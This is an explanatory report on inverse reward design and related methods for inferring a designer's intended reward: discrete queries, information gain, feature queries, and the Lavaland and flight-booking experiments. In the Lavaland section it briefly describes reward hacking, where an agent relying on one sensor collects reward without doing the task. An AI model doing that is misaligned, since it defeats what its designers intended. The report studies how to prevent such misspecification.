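# Active Queries and Divide-and-Conquer Design for Inferring a Designer's Intended Reward

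## A written reward as evidence about the intended one

Reward design is the task of writing a numerical function that specifies what an artificial agent should achieve. The agent looks for the behavior that earns the highest total reward. A designer can usually recognize good behavior but cannot state exactly what makes it good, and writes the function with a limited set of situations in mind. In other situations, the same function can lead the agent to do things the designer never wanted. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, has the agent treat the written function as evidence about the designer's wishes and infer what else the designer might have meant. Two methods from 2018 extend this idea to get more information from the designer. One asks the designer to choose among a few candidate rewards, and the other lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment.

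### Rewards, features and planning

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that returns a number for each step, and a discount factor that weighs near rewards against distant ones. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Planning means computing the policy or trajectory with the highest total reward. In this report, "environment" means everything in the Markov decision process except the reward function, so one reward function can apply in many environments.

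Most of the work on inferring intended rewards assumes that rewards are linear in features. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses or how close its arm comes to a vase. Collect the feature totals in a vector $\phi(\xi)$ and give each feature a weight. The reward of the trajectory is then

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

Writing a reward now means choosing the weights $w$. Very different weights can produce the same behavior. Doubling every weight doesn't change which trajectory is best, and a weight on a feature that never occurs in an environment has no effect there.

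The *intended reward*, with weights $w^*$, is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants in every environment (papers usually call it the true reward). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that this function is too complex to codify exactly. The designer instead writes a *proxy reward*, with weights $\tilde w$, while looking at one or more training environments. The agent later has to act in test environments that the designer has not seen.

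*Regret* measures the damage. It is the intended reward of the best possible plan minus the intended reward of the plan the agent follows:

$$\text{regret} = r(\xi_{\text{best}}; w^*) - r(\xi_{\text{agent}}; w^*).$$

An agent with zero regret does as well as one that had the intended reward from the start. Regret is measured in the units of the reward function, so a regret of 6 in one experiment is not comparable with a regret of 6 in another.

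### How designers tune rewards

Designers write a reward, let the agent plan or learn with it, watch the behavior, and revise the reward if the behavior looks wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight publications whose authors explained their reward design process, the team had defined a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the learned behavior satisfied them. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

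Written reward functions are often wrong even when the task is tiny. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world where it has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best behavior under the expert's reward function differed significantly from what the expert wanted. This was partly because experts tended to use rewards to rate how good each state and action was, whereas a learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, so a modest reward collected at every step can add up to more than the reward for the goal. Booth and colleagues take their findings as empirical support for treating written rewards as observations about a goal.

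Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implements 14 published methods for a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behavior and revising the reward. Most of them use a language model to write the reward. (The paper abbreviates iterative reward design as IRD, which elsewhere stands for inverse reward design.) Automation makes the loop easier to run but doesn't establish whether the reward is the intended one. Among 67 policies trained to walk or crawl with a simulated humanoid body, nine scored above 75% on the reward that came with the environment, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors, but a hand-scripted policy that hopped while facing backward earned a comparable score, which is hard to attribute to the raters' taste.

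### Inferring the intended reward from the proxy

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces its method with a story about Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects the robot to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favors short routes and discourages grass. Then the robot meets lava. Alice's reward doesn't account for lava because she never thought of it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

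Her reward is still evidence that the behavior it produces is good in the terrain she did consider, which had only dirt and grass. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behavior there, so the robot has no grounds for preferring the reward Alice wrote to the one with the penalty.

Making this precise takes a *designer model* (papers call it the observation model), which gives the probability that a designer with a given intended reward writes a given proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build theirs as follows. Take a proxy $\tilde w$ and let the agent plan with it in the training environment $\tilde M$. Record the average feature totals $\tilde\phi$ of the resulting behavior. Score that behavior with the *intended* weights, which gives $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$. The designer is more likely to pick proxies whose behavior scores well:

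$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero, the designer picks a proxy at random. When $\beta$ is large, the designer almost always picks a proxy that produces the best available behavior. The choice depends only on differences in score. If one proxy's behavior scores $\Delta$ higher than another's, the designer prefers it with odds of $\exp(\beta\Delta)$ to one.

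In an invented example, the training environment offers two routes to the target, ten steps on dirt or six steps across grass. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward, and every grass cell subtracts a further $g$, which the agent does not know. The designer chooses between two proxies, one for each route. If $g$ is 2, the dirt route scores −10 and the grass route −18, a difference of 8. The designer then picks the dirt proxy 98% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$, but only 69% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

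Bayes' rule turns the model around. The agent starts from a prior $P(w)$ over possible intended weights, observes the proxy, and obtains the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Suppose the agent thinks $g$ is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 5, and sees the designer choose the dirt proxy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the designer would make that choice with probability 0.12 if $g = 0$, 0.98 if $g = 2$ and very nearly 1 if $g = 5$. The posterior is therefore 5.7% for $g = 0$, 46.7% for $g = 2$ and 47.6% for $g = 5$. The agent has learned that grass is bad, but almost nothing about the size of the penalty.

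The choice of $\beta$ affects how much the agent infers from one answer. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that too low a value is inefficient, since the agent discounts good answers, and that a high value can lead to overfitting, where the agent mistakes a slip for a firm preference. The model also assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones and that errors are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may instead make systematic errors, which this update does not allow for.

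### The normalizing constant

The term $Z(w)$ is the sum (or, for continuous weights, the integral) of $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi)$ over the behaviors of all the proxies the designer could have written. In the example, the dirt route scores −10 whatever the grass penalty is, so the numerator is the same for all three candidates. Everything the agent learned therefore came from $Z$, through how the rejected grass route would have scored. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have used the word.

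$Z$ also keeps the inference from favoring rewards that score every trajectory highly. A candidate that adds 100 points to every trajectory raises the score of the chosen behavior, but it raises the scores of the alternatives by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

Computing $Z$ requires the agent to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy, to find out what behavior each one produces. Twenty features with ten settings each give $10^{20}$ proxies. The agent can store the trajectories it finds for a proxy and score them under any number of candidate intended rewards, as Mindermann and colleagues do, so it plans once per proxy rather than once for every pair of proxy and intended reward.

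Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each, and uses the sample in place of the full set. Including the candidate $w$ itself in the sample helped. The second borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of behavior. The agent plans with the proxy, treats the resulting behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from these imaginary demonstrations. A higher $\beta$ represents more trust in the designer.

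### Acting on the posterior

The simplest way to plan with the posterior is to maximize expected reward. With linear rewards, this means averaging the weights over the posterior and planning with the average, which is easy but discards the uncertainty. For example, no trajectory in the training environment touches lava, so the lava weight appears neither in the numerator nor in $Z$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. If that prior is centered on zero, the average lava weight is zero, and the agent drives into the lava just as it would have with Alice's original proxy.

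Cautious planning makes use of the spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose reward is highest under the worst of them:

$$\xi = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

Some of the sampled weights will penalize lava heavily, so the agent goes around it. But rewards have no natural zero, and the worst case depends on where zero is set. If one option's features all happen to be zero, it scores zero under every sample and looks safe, so the agent picks it unless the alternative is better under every sample. The agent therefore has to measure rewards against some reference. In a preliminary comparison, the average feature totals from the training environment worked best as the reference, probably because the test environments resembled it. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking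 it once for the whole trajectory, because a single sample then doesn't have to give every kind of terrain a low reward.

Caution can also lead an agent to choose the worse route. In the grass example, a test environment might offer a route of 30 steps on dirt or one of six steps across grass. The posterior average for $g$ is about 3.3, so an agent that plans on the average crosses the grass. If the intended penalty is 5, the grass route scores −36 against −30 for dirt, and the regret is 6. A cautious agent plans for $g = 5$ and takes the dirt. If the intended penalty is 2, the grass would have scored −18, and the cautious agent's regret is 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

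### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. They compared an agent that planned cautiously using the posterior with one that treated the proxy as the true reward, counting the runs in which each entered a lava cell.

In the two simpler set-ups, the agent could perceive terrain directly. One repeated Alice's oversight, with a lava feature that never occurred in training. The other gave the agent two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. A proxy that relies on a single sensor is then open to *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task. The posterior contained rewards that relied on either sensor, and the cautious agent headed for the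 target that both sensors registered as the target.

The two harder set-ups had no lava feature. Each terrain type produced varied 50-dimensional readings, and the designer's reward covered only dirt, grass and target. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw readings, the results were much like those of the simple set-ups. Every method did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target before the reward was calculated.

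Across the set-ups, the cautious agent entered lava less often than the literal one. This is evidence about inference and planning but not about designers, because the experimenters drew the proxy reward at random in the simple set-ups and fixed its values themselves in the hard ones. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of the caution, and when a feature never occurs in training, it is the caution that keeps the agent out of the lava.

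### What a single proxy leaves open

An agent can learn from a single final proxy which behavior is best in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues observe that it learns little about how the designer ranks the other behaviors. This is why the posterior in the grass example could not separate a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 5. The ten-step dirt path is best under both, so more careful inference from that one choice would not distinguish them.

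Suppose the training environment also has a roundabout dirt path of 30 steps. No sensible proxy sends the agent that way, so the designer never has to consider it in ordinary reward design. But if the designer had to choose between a reward that leads to the roundabout path and one that leads across the grass, the answer would depend on whether the penalty is 2 or 5. Mindermann and colleagues have the agent look for such choices and ask the designer to pick from a small set of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. However, no comparison of behaviors in the training environment can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from it, such as lava.

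The other difficulty is the work of producing the proxy. Inverse reward design starts from a reward that already works in training, so when there are several training environments, the designer has to find one set of weights that works in all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe a typical cycle in which a change that corrects the behavior in one environment breaks it in another, and the designer has to revise the weights again. For example, a household robot arm has to keep clear of furniture, give fragile objects a wider berth, and stay further from a person's head than from the torso. It is easier to find weights that balance these requirements in one room than in every room. Ratner and colleagues therefore let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The agent then infers a common reward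 by applying nearly the same designer model to each environment and multiplying the results.

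## Choosing one reward from a small set: the flight-booking experiment

Mindermann and colleagues explain their method, active inverse reward design, using the example of an assistant that books flights. Its designer, another Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a layover and 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. The best flight for her in the training environment is nonstop and costs 7 dollars.

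Alice begins with a reward that counts only the price, and the assistant books a 6-dollar flight. She sees that the 7-dollar flight is better because it is nonstop, so she adds a penalty of 5 per stop. The assistant now books the 7-dollar flight, which is the right choice in training, so Alice believes she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and when the assistant later chooses among other flights, it books a cheap overnight one that she doesn't want.

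Inverse reward design can't fill this gap from Alice's final reward, for the same reason that it couldn't determine the size of the grass penalty. Mindermann and colleagues point out that even a person who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers couldn't say whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight or an expensive daytime one.

### A choice between two suboptimal flights

The remedy is to limit Alice's choices. Suppose the agent already knows that she dislikes layovers. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops but weigh price and overnight legs differently. One leads the assistant to book an 8-dollar daytime flight, and the other a 6-dollar overnight flight. Alice would rather have the 7-dollar nonstop flight, but neither reward leads to it. She picks the reward that leads to the 8-dollar flight, and the agent can infer that avoiding the overnight leg is probably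 worth more than 2 dollars to her.

A question of this kind is a *discrete query*: a small finite set of reward functions from which the designer picks the best. Alice doesn't have to judge the weights themselves. She can look at the flight that each reward leads to and pick the reward with the better flight. The agent then updates its beliefs with the designer model from inverse reward design, except that the normalizing constant covers only the options in the question $Q$:

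$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, Q) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\sum_{\tilde w' \in Q} \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi'\right)}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi'$ stands for the feature totals that option $\tilde w'$ produces in training. With two options, the sum has only two terms.

A simplified example shows how Alice's answer changes the agent's belief about the overnight penalty. The two flights have the same number of stops, so only the price and the overnight penalty matter. The agent thinks the penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the penalty is 3, the daytime flight scores −8 and the overnight flight −9, and Alice picks the daytime flight with probability 0.73. If the penalty is 0, the scores are −8 and −6, and she picks the daytime flight with probability 0.12. If she picks the daytime flight, the agent's probability that the penalty is 3 rises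 from 0.50 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. If she picks the overnight flight, it falls to 0.23.

Now the nonstop flight is back on the list. We assume that it flies by day and that each of the other two flights has one layover, which lowers its score by 5 points. The nonstop flight scores −7 and the daytime flight −13, while the overnight flight scores −14 if the penalty is 3 and −11 if it is 0. Alice picks the nonstop flight 99.7% of the time if the penalty is 3 and 98.0% of the time if it is 0. Her choice moves the agent's belief that the penalty is 3 from 50% to only 50.4%. The agent learns almost nothing because the nonstop flight is so much better than the others that her choice is easy to predict.

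### Information gain

The agent needs a way to tell in advance which questions are worth asking. Mindermann and colleagues use the *information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty about the intended reward to fall once it has the answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. With $D$ standing for all earlier questions and answers, the gain from a question is

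$$\text{gain}(Q) = H[\tilde w \mid Q, D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{w^* \sim P(w^* \mid D)}\, H[\tilde w \mid Q, w^*].$$

The term $H[\tilde w \mid Q, D]$ is the agent's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The formula subtracts the expected uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the intended reward, because the designer's choice is partly random. This remaining uncertainty is high when the options are about equally good to the designer. A question scores well if the agent can't predict the answer but the designer would have little trouble giving it.

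Both terms are entropies over answers, and a question has only a few possible answers, so the agent can score a question without computing its full posterior after each answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), which Mindermann and colleagues cite for the criterion, describes it as a search for the question whose outcome the remaining hypotheses disagree about most.

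In the illustration, the agent predicts that Alice will pick the daytime flight with probability 0.43, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. The entropy of her choice would be 0.84 bits if the penalty were 3 and 0.53 bits if it were 0, or 0.68 on average. The question's expected information gain is the difference, about 0.30 bits. Computing the gain from the agent's beliefs gives the same figure, because the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the penalty and expects to have 0.70 bits left after she answers.

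Other questions about the same penalty are worth less (all figures in bits, with $\beta = 1$):

| Options in the question | Agent's uncertainty about the answer | Designer's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-dollar daytime, 6-dollar overnight | 0.984 | 0.684 | 0.300 |
| The same two and the 7-dollar nonstop | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.007 |
| Two identical flights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
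| 6-dollar daytime, 16-dollar daytime | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The two identical flights show why the agent has to subtract the designer's uncertainty. The agent can't predict Alice's answer, but only because she would be choosing at random. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found this problem in an earlier criterion for comparing trajectories, which selects the question expected to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that a question with identical options gets the best possible score under that criterion and the worst under information gain. Questions with distinct options can be nearly as bad. A robot learning how fast to move may ask whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which splits the candidates in half but is nearly impossible to answer.

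Bıyık and colleagues also tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people in a task with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion had chosen them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They chose between trajectories rather than reward functions, but a designer can answer a discrete query by comparing the behavior each reward produces, so there is some reason to expect the same benefit for discrete queries.

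The information gain depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the question about the daytime and overnight flights yields 0.09 bits, because Alice's answer is then less reliable. With a designer who never errs, it yields the full 1 bit. An agent that overestimates $\beta$ will therefore overestimate how much it can learn from a question, as well as how reliable the answer is.

The agent can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and show that the agent should stop exactly when the result is negative for every remaining question. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the designer's time is worth. Mindermann and colleagues avoid this decision by asking a fixed number of questions.

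### What pairwise questions can reveal

If a designer never makes mistakes and has 100 proxies to choose from, ordinary inverse reward design has at most 100 possible outcomes, because the designer only names the best proxy. If the agent can instead ask about any two proxies at a time, it can eventually rank all of them, and there are 100! possible rankings, a number with 158 digits. Mindermann and colleagues give this theoretical argument for small questions. It describes what the answers could reveal in the limit, but sorting 100 items takes at least 525 pairwise answers, which is too many to ask of a designer in practice.

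However, the agent needs only the comparisons that narrow down the weights, not the complete order. Alice's choice of the 8-dollar daytime flight over the 6-dollar overnight one indicates an overnight penalty above 2. If the training environment also had a 10-dollar daytime flight, the agent could ask whether she would take that over the 6-dollar overnight flight. Her refusal would indicate a penalty below 4. Together, these comparisons would place the penalty, which is actually 3, between 2 and 4, and neither involves her favorite flight. The agent can only compare behaviors that the training environment allows, so the gaps between the available flights limit how narrow this range can get.

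The designer ends up comparing flights, so the agent could show two trajectories directly, as several earlier methods do, instead of offering reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues argue that the space of rewards is usually much smaller and more structured than the space of trajectories, which makes good questions easier to find. Every behavior the designer sees is also the best one for some reward, so it should make more sense than a random trajectory. Both advantages are plausible, but their experiments don't compare reward questions with trajectory questions.

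### Building questions from a pool

Finding the best question would mean scoring every possible set of proxy rewards. With 100 proxies and five options per question, there are about 75 million sets. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the question greedily, which takes about 400 evaluations. The agent starts with one proxy picked at random. It then tries adding each remaining proxy and keeps the one that gives the highest information gain, repeating this until the question has five options.

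Before the session with the designer, the agent draws a random pool of proxies, plans with each one, and stores the resulting trajectories. All of its questions come from this pool, so it doesn't need to plan during the session.

A pool of 100 proxies can be enough for a space of 20 weights because many different rewards lead to the same behavior. This ambiguity makes it harder to infer a reward from behavior, but it helps with building questions, since the agent can discard most proxies and still ask about most of the distinct behaviors. The intended reward doesn't have to be in the pool, because the agent maintains its posterior over a separate, much larger set of candidates. The pool only limits which comparisons the agent can request.

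### The experimental set-up

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simulated domains. In the flight domain, each environment had 100 flights with 20 features, with each feature value drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The agent made one choice and the episode ended. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method is generally overkill for one-step problems like this. The other domain, Chilly World, was a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects in random places. Its 20 features were the distances to the objects. The intended reward gave each object a temperature, and the agent had to get close to the hot objects and stay away from the cold ones, sometimes going around walls to do so.

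The agent asked all its questions about one training environment. After each of 20 questions, the experimenters recorded its remaining uncertainty about the intended reward and measured its regret in 100 test environments, which had either new flights or the same objects in new places. In these tests, the agent planned with the average reward under its posterior. This leaves out the caution that kept the agent away from lava in the original inverse reward design experiments, so differences in regret come from what the agent has learned.

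In most runs there were a million candidate intended rewards, with weights between −9 and 9, and the agent initially considered them equally likely. Identifying the right one takes about 20 bits of information. A question with five options can yield at most 2.3 bits, so even a perfect designer would have to answer at least nine questions.

Instead of asking people these questions, the experimenters simulated the answers with the same designer model that the agent used to interpret them, with $\beta$ at 0.5 on both sides. They also drew the intended reward from the agent's own list of candidates. The agent's assumptions about the designer were therefore exactly right, which they would not be for a real designer. The simulated designers were also reliable, even with $\beta$ at 0.5. With weights and features on these scales, two randomly chosen flights typically differ by about 20 points in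 intended reward, so the odds that the model picks the better one are more than 10,000 to one. It makes mistakes mainly when the options are close. Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work.

### Small questions, large questions and active selection

The first experiment tested whether small questions help even when the agent picks them at random. Mindermann and colleagues compared random questions with 2, 10 and 50 options to full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from all the proxies. To make the full version computable, they reduced the number of rewards to 10,000 and used the same set for proxies and intended rewards. They also repeated the full version 20 times to see where it would converge, although in practice a designer would do it only once.

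On the first question, more options gave better results. Choosing from 10,000 proxies directly identifies the best behavior in training, while choosing between two gives at most one bit of information. But after as few as five questions, the agent that asked smaller questions had lower regret in the test environments than full inverse reward design. A designer who has picked the best of 10,000 proxies will pick a similar one when asked again, so further rounds add little. Smaller sets often leave out the best behaviors, so the designer has to rank the others. Larger questions sped up early learning but could leave the agent with higher regret at the end.

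In the next experiment, the agent asked questions with five options drawn from a pool of 100 proxies. Greedy selection by information gain did substantially better than random selection, and the gap grew over time. Early on, the agent is uncertain about so much that almost any question is informative, but later a random question is unlikely to address the few things it is still unsure about. Full inverse reward design remained too uncertain to do well in the test environments.

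Mindermann and colleagues couldn't score all 75 million possible questions to check whether greedy selection missed better ones, so they compared it with a search that scored 10,000 random questions and asked the best one. Greedy selection performed just as well with far less computation. An easy improvement therefore looks unlikely, though both methods may have fallen well short of the best possible question.

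Mindermann and colleagues also added up the test regret after every question, so that an agent gets credit for learning early. With active selection, larger discrete queries did substantially better on this measure, which seems to contradict the result on size. Part of the explanation is that the sum gives weight to the first few questions, where large sets have their advantage. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because the intended rewards in this one were nonlinear. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with large questions and moving to smaller ones, but did not test this.

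The comparison also depends on how effort is measured. The experiments counted questions, so picking from two rewards counted the same as picking from 50. One round of full inverse reward design also counted the same, although it stands for the whole trial-and-error process of designing a reward. Counting questions therefore makes small ones look less efficient than they probably are. The simulated designer also answered large questions as accurately as small ones. Mindermann and colleagues call this unrealistic. They also designed feature queries, in which the designer sets a few weights, because even two suboptimal behaviors can be hard to rank when they are very different.

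In a follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) argues that a single training environment shows only some aspects of a reward and leaves out features the agent will meet later. His agent collects a batch of environments and selects the question with the highest information gain across the batch. The designer answers it separately for each environment, since the reward that does best in one may do badly in another. Liampas reports faster and more accurate learning than with the earlier methods. But one question for a batch of ten environments requires ten answers, so counting only the questions would exaggerate how much effort the designer saves.

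### Whether information about the reward improves behavior

Information gain gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the intended reward, but the designer cares about what the agent does, and some uncertainty doesn't affect that. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two plans are worth considering. Both pick up the cherry and neither can reach the pear, so the robot only has to choose between the apple and the corn. An agent trying to learn the whole reward asks about all four foods, although it only needs to ask about those two.

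Their method selects questions in two steps. The agent first collects plans that might be optimal, by sampling rewards from its posterior and planning with each. From these it takes the two plans $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in total reward it is most uncertain about. Then it asks the question that tells it most about this difference:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q}\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\; \text{answer to } Q \mid D\big),$$

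where $G(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent expects from plan $\pi$, and $I$ is information gain, here about the difference instead of the reward function.

The improvement can be large. In one test, a simulated robot learned to move along a corridor and stop at a goal from simulated ratings of short clips. After 20 ratings, Lindner and colleagues measured a regret of 2.4 with their method for a swimming robot, 13.3 with information gain about the reward, and 11.8 with random questions. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Information gain did no better than random questions because the agent spread its questions over the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter for finding a good plan. The gap was small in a driving task with comparisons of trajectories, and the method did worse than random questions in a few standard locomotion tasks. It also needed up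 to 40 hours of computation in the corridor tests, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

The objection is sound when the agent will act in the environment it asks about, but inverse reward design aims to learn a reward that generalizes to other environments. In the illustration with Alice's three flights, the nonstop flight is best whether the overnight penalty is 0 or 3, so an agent designed only to act well in the training environment would have no reason to ask about overnight flights. It would later make the mistake that the question prevents. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which targets a good policy in a single environment, might not be the best way to learn a reward that generalizes. They propose aiming at a distribution of environments as future work.

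Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, take up this idea. The person running the system chooses a measure $f$ of how similarly two rewards behave, for instance how similarly they rank trajectories from the environment where the agent will eventually work. The agent then asks the question after which two rewards drawn from its posterior would, on average, agree most:

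$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\; \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \sim P(w \mid D,\, Q,\, \text{answer})}\, f(R_w, R_{w'}).$$

If all the remaining plausible rewards would lead to the same behavior in that environment, the agent has nothing left to ask, even if the rewards' weights differ. In one simulated test, the agent asked about the movements of one model of robot arm and had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient with a different model. In another, it learned about writing quality from comments in a veterinary forum and applied the result to a philosophy forum. Ellis and colleagues found that, in both of these tests and a synthetic one, choosing questions by their criterion produced rewards that transferred better than choosing them by information gain.

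A criterion of this kind requires sample trajectories from the environment where the agent will act. A designer who can supply a few typical test environments should probably prefer it. If the designer doesn't know what the agent will encounter, reducing uncertainty about every weight is a reasonable fallback.

The experiments by Mindermann and colleagues are a fairly easy test of information gain in this respect. In the flight domain, all 20 features vary equally in training and testing, so the weights matter about equally and learning the reward is close to learning how to act. Their finding that active questions reduce test regret is good evidence for domains like that, but weaker evidence for an agent with hundreds of features of which only a handful will ever affect its choices.

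Information gain also depends on what the agent believes before it asks. Suppose the agent in the illustration had taken Alice's silence about overnight flights as a sign that she didn't mind them, and had given the penalty of 3 a probability of only 5%. The question about the two flights would then be worth 0.07 bits instead of 0.30, and the agent might spend its time on something else. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. People tend to neglect some features when they demonstrate a task, and the robot can become confident in the wrong weights for those features. Before asking anything, the robot in the paper estimates which features the person neglected and discards its beliefs about them. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about those features.

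In simulation, this raised the quality of the learned behavior by 13% after five questions, compared with the usual starting beliefs. Merker and colleagues also found a significant improvement with 12 people who compared trajectories of a robot carrying coffee. In that study, the experimenters told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. A robot in use would have to identify that feature itself. In the simulations, the robot sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected, discarded what it had correctly learned, and did worse until the answers made up for the loss.

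## Setting a few weights at a time: feature queries

Mindermann and colleagues meant their second type of question, the *feature query*, to be easier to answer than a choice between very different behaviors. The agent fixes most of the weights in a reward function and asks the designer to set the rest (one to three weights in the experiments). The researchers imagine an interface with a slider for each free weight, so the designer can move a slider and watch the behavior change.

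Suppose there are $D$ features. A feature query of size $K$ consists of a set $S$ of $K$ free features and a fixed value $v_i$ for the weight of every other feature. It offers the designer all the reward functions that agree with the fixed values:

$$Q(S, v) = \{\, w \in \mathbb{R}^D : w_i = v_i \ \text{ for all } i \notin S \,\}.$$

Alice's settings complete the reward function, and the agent treats the result as her choice from this set. The designer model is the same as for discrete queries.

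### Why the agent supplies the other weights

Mindermann and colleagues fix the other weights, although it would be simpler to leave them out and ask Alice only how she trades off two features. They do this because people are much better at judging behavior than at designing rewards. The agent needs a complete reward function to plan, so without the fixed weights it would have no behavior to show her. With them, Alice can judge the behavior in front of her without worrying about what her settings would do in some unusual case.

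The fixed weights also determine which behaviors the sliders can reach. Take Alice's three flights again: a 6-dollar overnight flight and an 8-dollar daytime flight with one layover each, and a 7-dollar nonstop daytime flight. The agent knows her other preferences but thinks her overnight penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and $\beta$ is 1. It gives her a slider for the overnight penalty with two positions, 0 and 3, and fixes the price weight at −1 per dollar. The value of the question now depends on the weight it fixes for layovers:

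| Fixed weight per layover | Flight booked with the slider at 0 | Flight booked with the slider at 3 | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7-dollar nonstop | 7-dollar nonstop | 0 |
| 0 | 6-dollar overnight | 7-dollar nonstop | 0.007 |
| +3 | 6-dollar overnight | 8-dollar daytime | 0.300 |

Alice wants a weight of −5 on layovers, but fixing it there makes the question useless because the assistant books the nonstop flight wherever she puts the slider. A weight of +3 treats layovers as a good thing, which she would never want, but it rules out the nonstop flight and leaves her with an informative choice between the other two. The agent therefore has to search for fixed weights that let the free ones affect the outcome, rather than just fill in its best guess.

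### How the agent builds the question

The agent picks the free features greedily. It tries each feature as the free one, looks for good fixed weights to go with it, and calculates the information gain of the resulting question. It keeps the feature with the highest gain and repeats the search if the question needs a second or third free feature. Finally, it optimizes the fixed weights once more.

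Calculating the information gain exactly is only practical for a finite number of options, so during the search the agent allows each free weight only a few values between −9 and 9: nine values if one weight is free, five each if two are free, and three each if three are free. This gives 9, 25 or 27 reward functions per question, so an answer can provide at most 3.2, 4.6 or 4.8 bits. Using more values in the search had little benefit. The designer's slider can still be as fine as one likes.

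The fixed weights are harder to choose because, with 20 features and one free weight, the agent has to find 19 numbers. Mindermann and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all 19 in small steps that increase the information gain. This requires a planner whose output changes smoothly with the weights. An ordinary planner always takes the best action, so a small change in a weight usually leaves the plan the same and occasionally changes it entirely. They therefore use soft value iteration, in which the agent takes better actions with higher probability, so a small change in the weights changes these probabilities only slightly.

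Gradient descent can get stuck at weights that no small change would improve, even when much better ones exist. A small random search for a good starting point improved the results considerably. The experiments used 20 random searches and 20 gradient steps. Random search also works reasonably well on its own, so the method can be used with planners that aren't differentiable.

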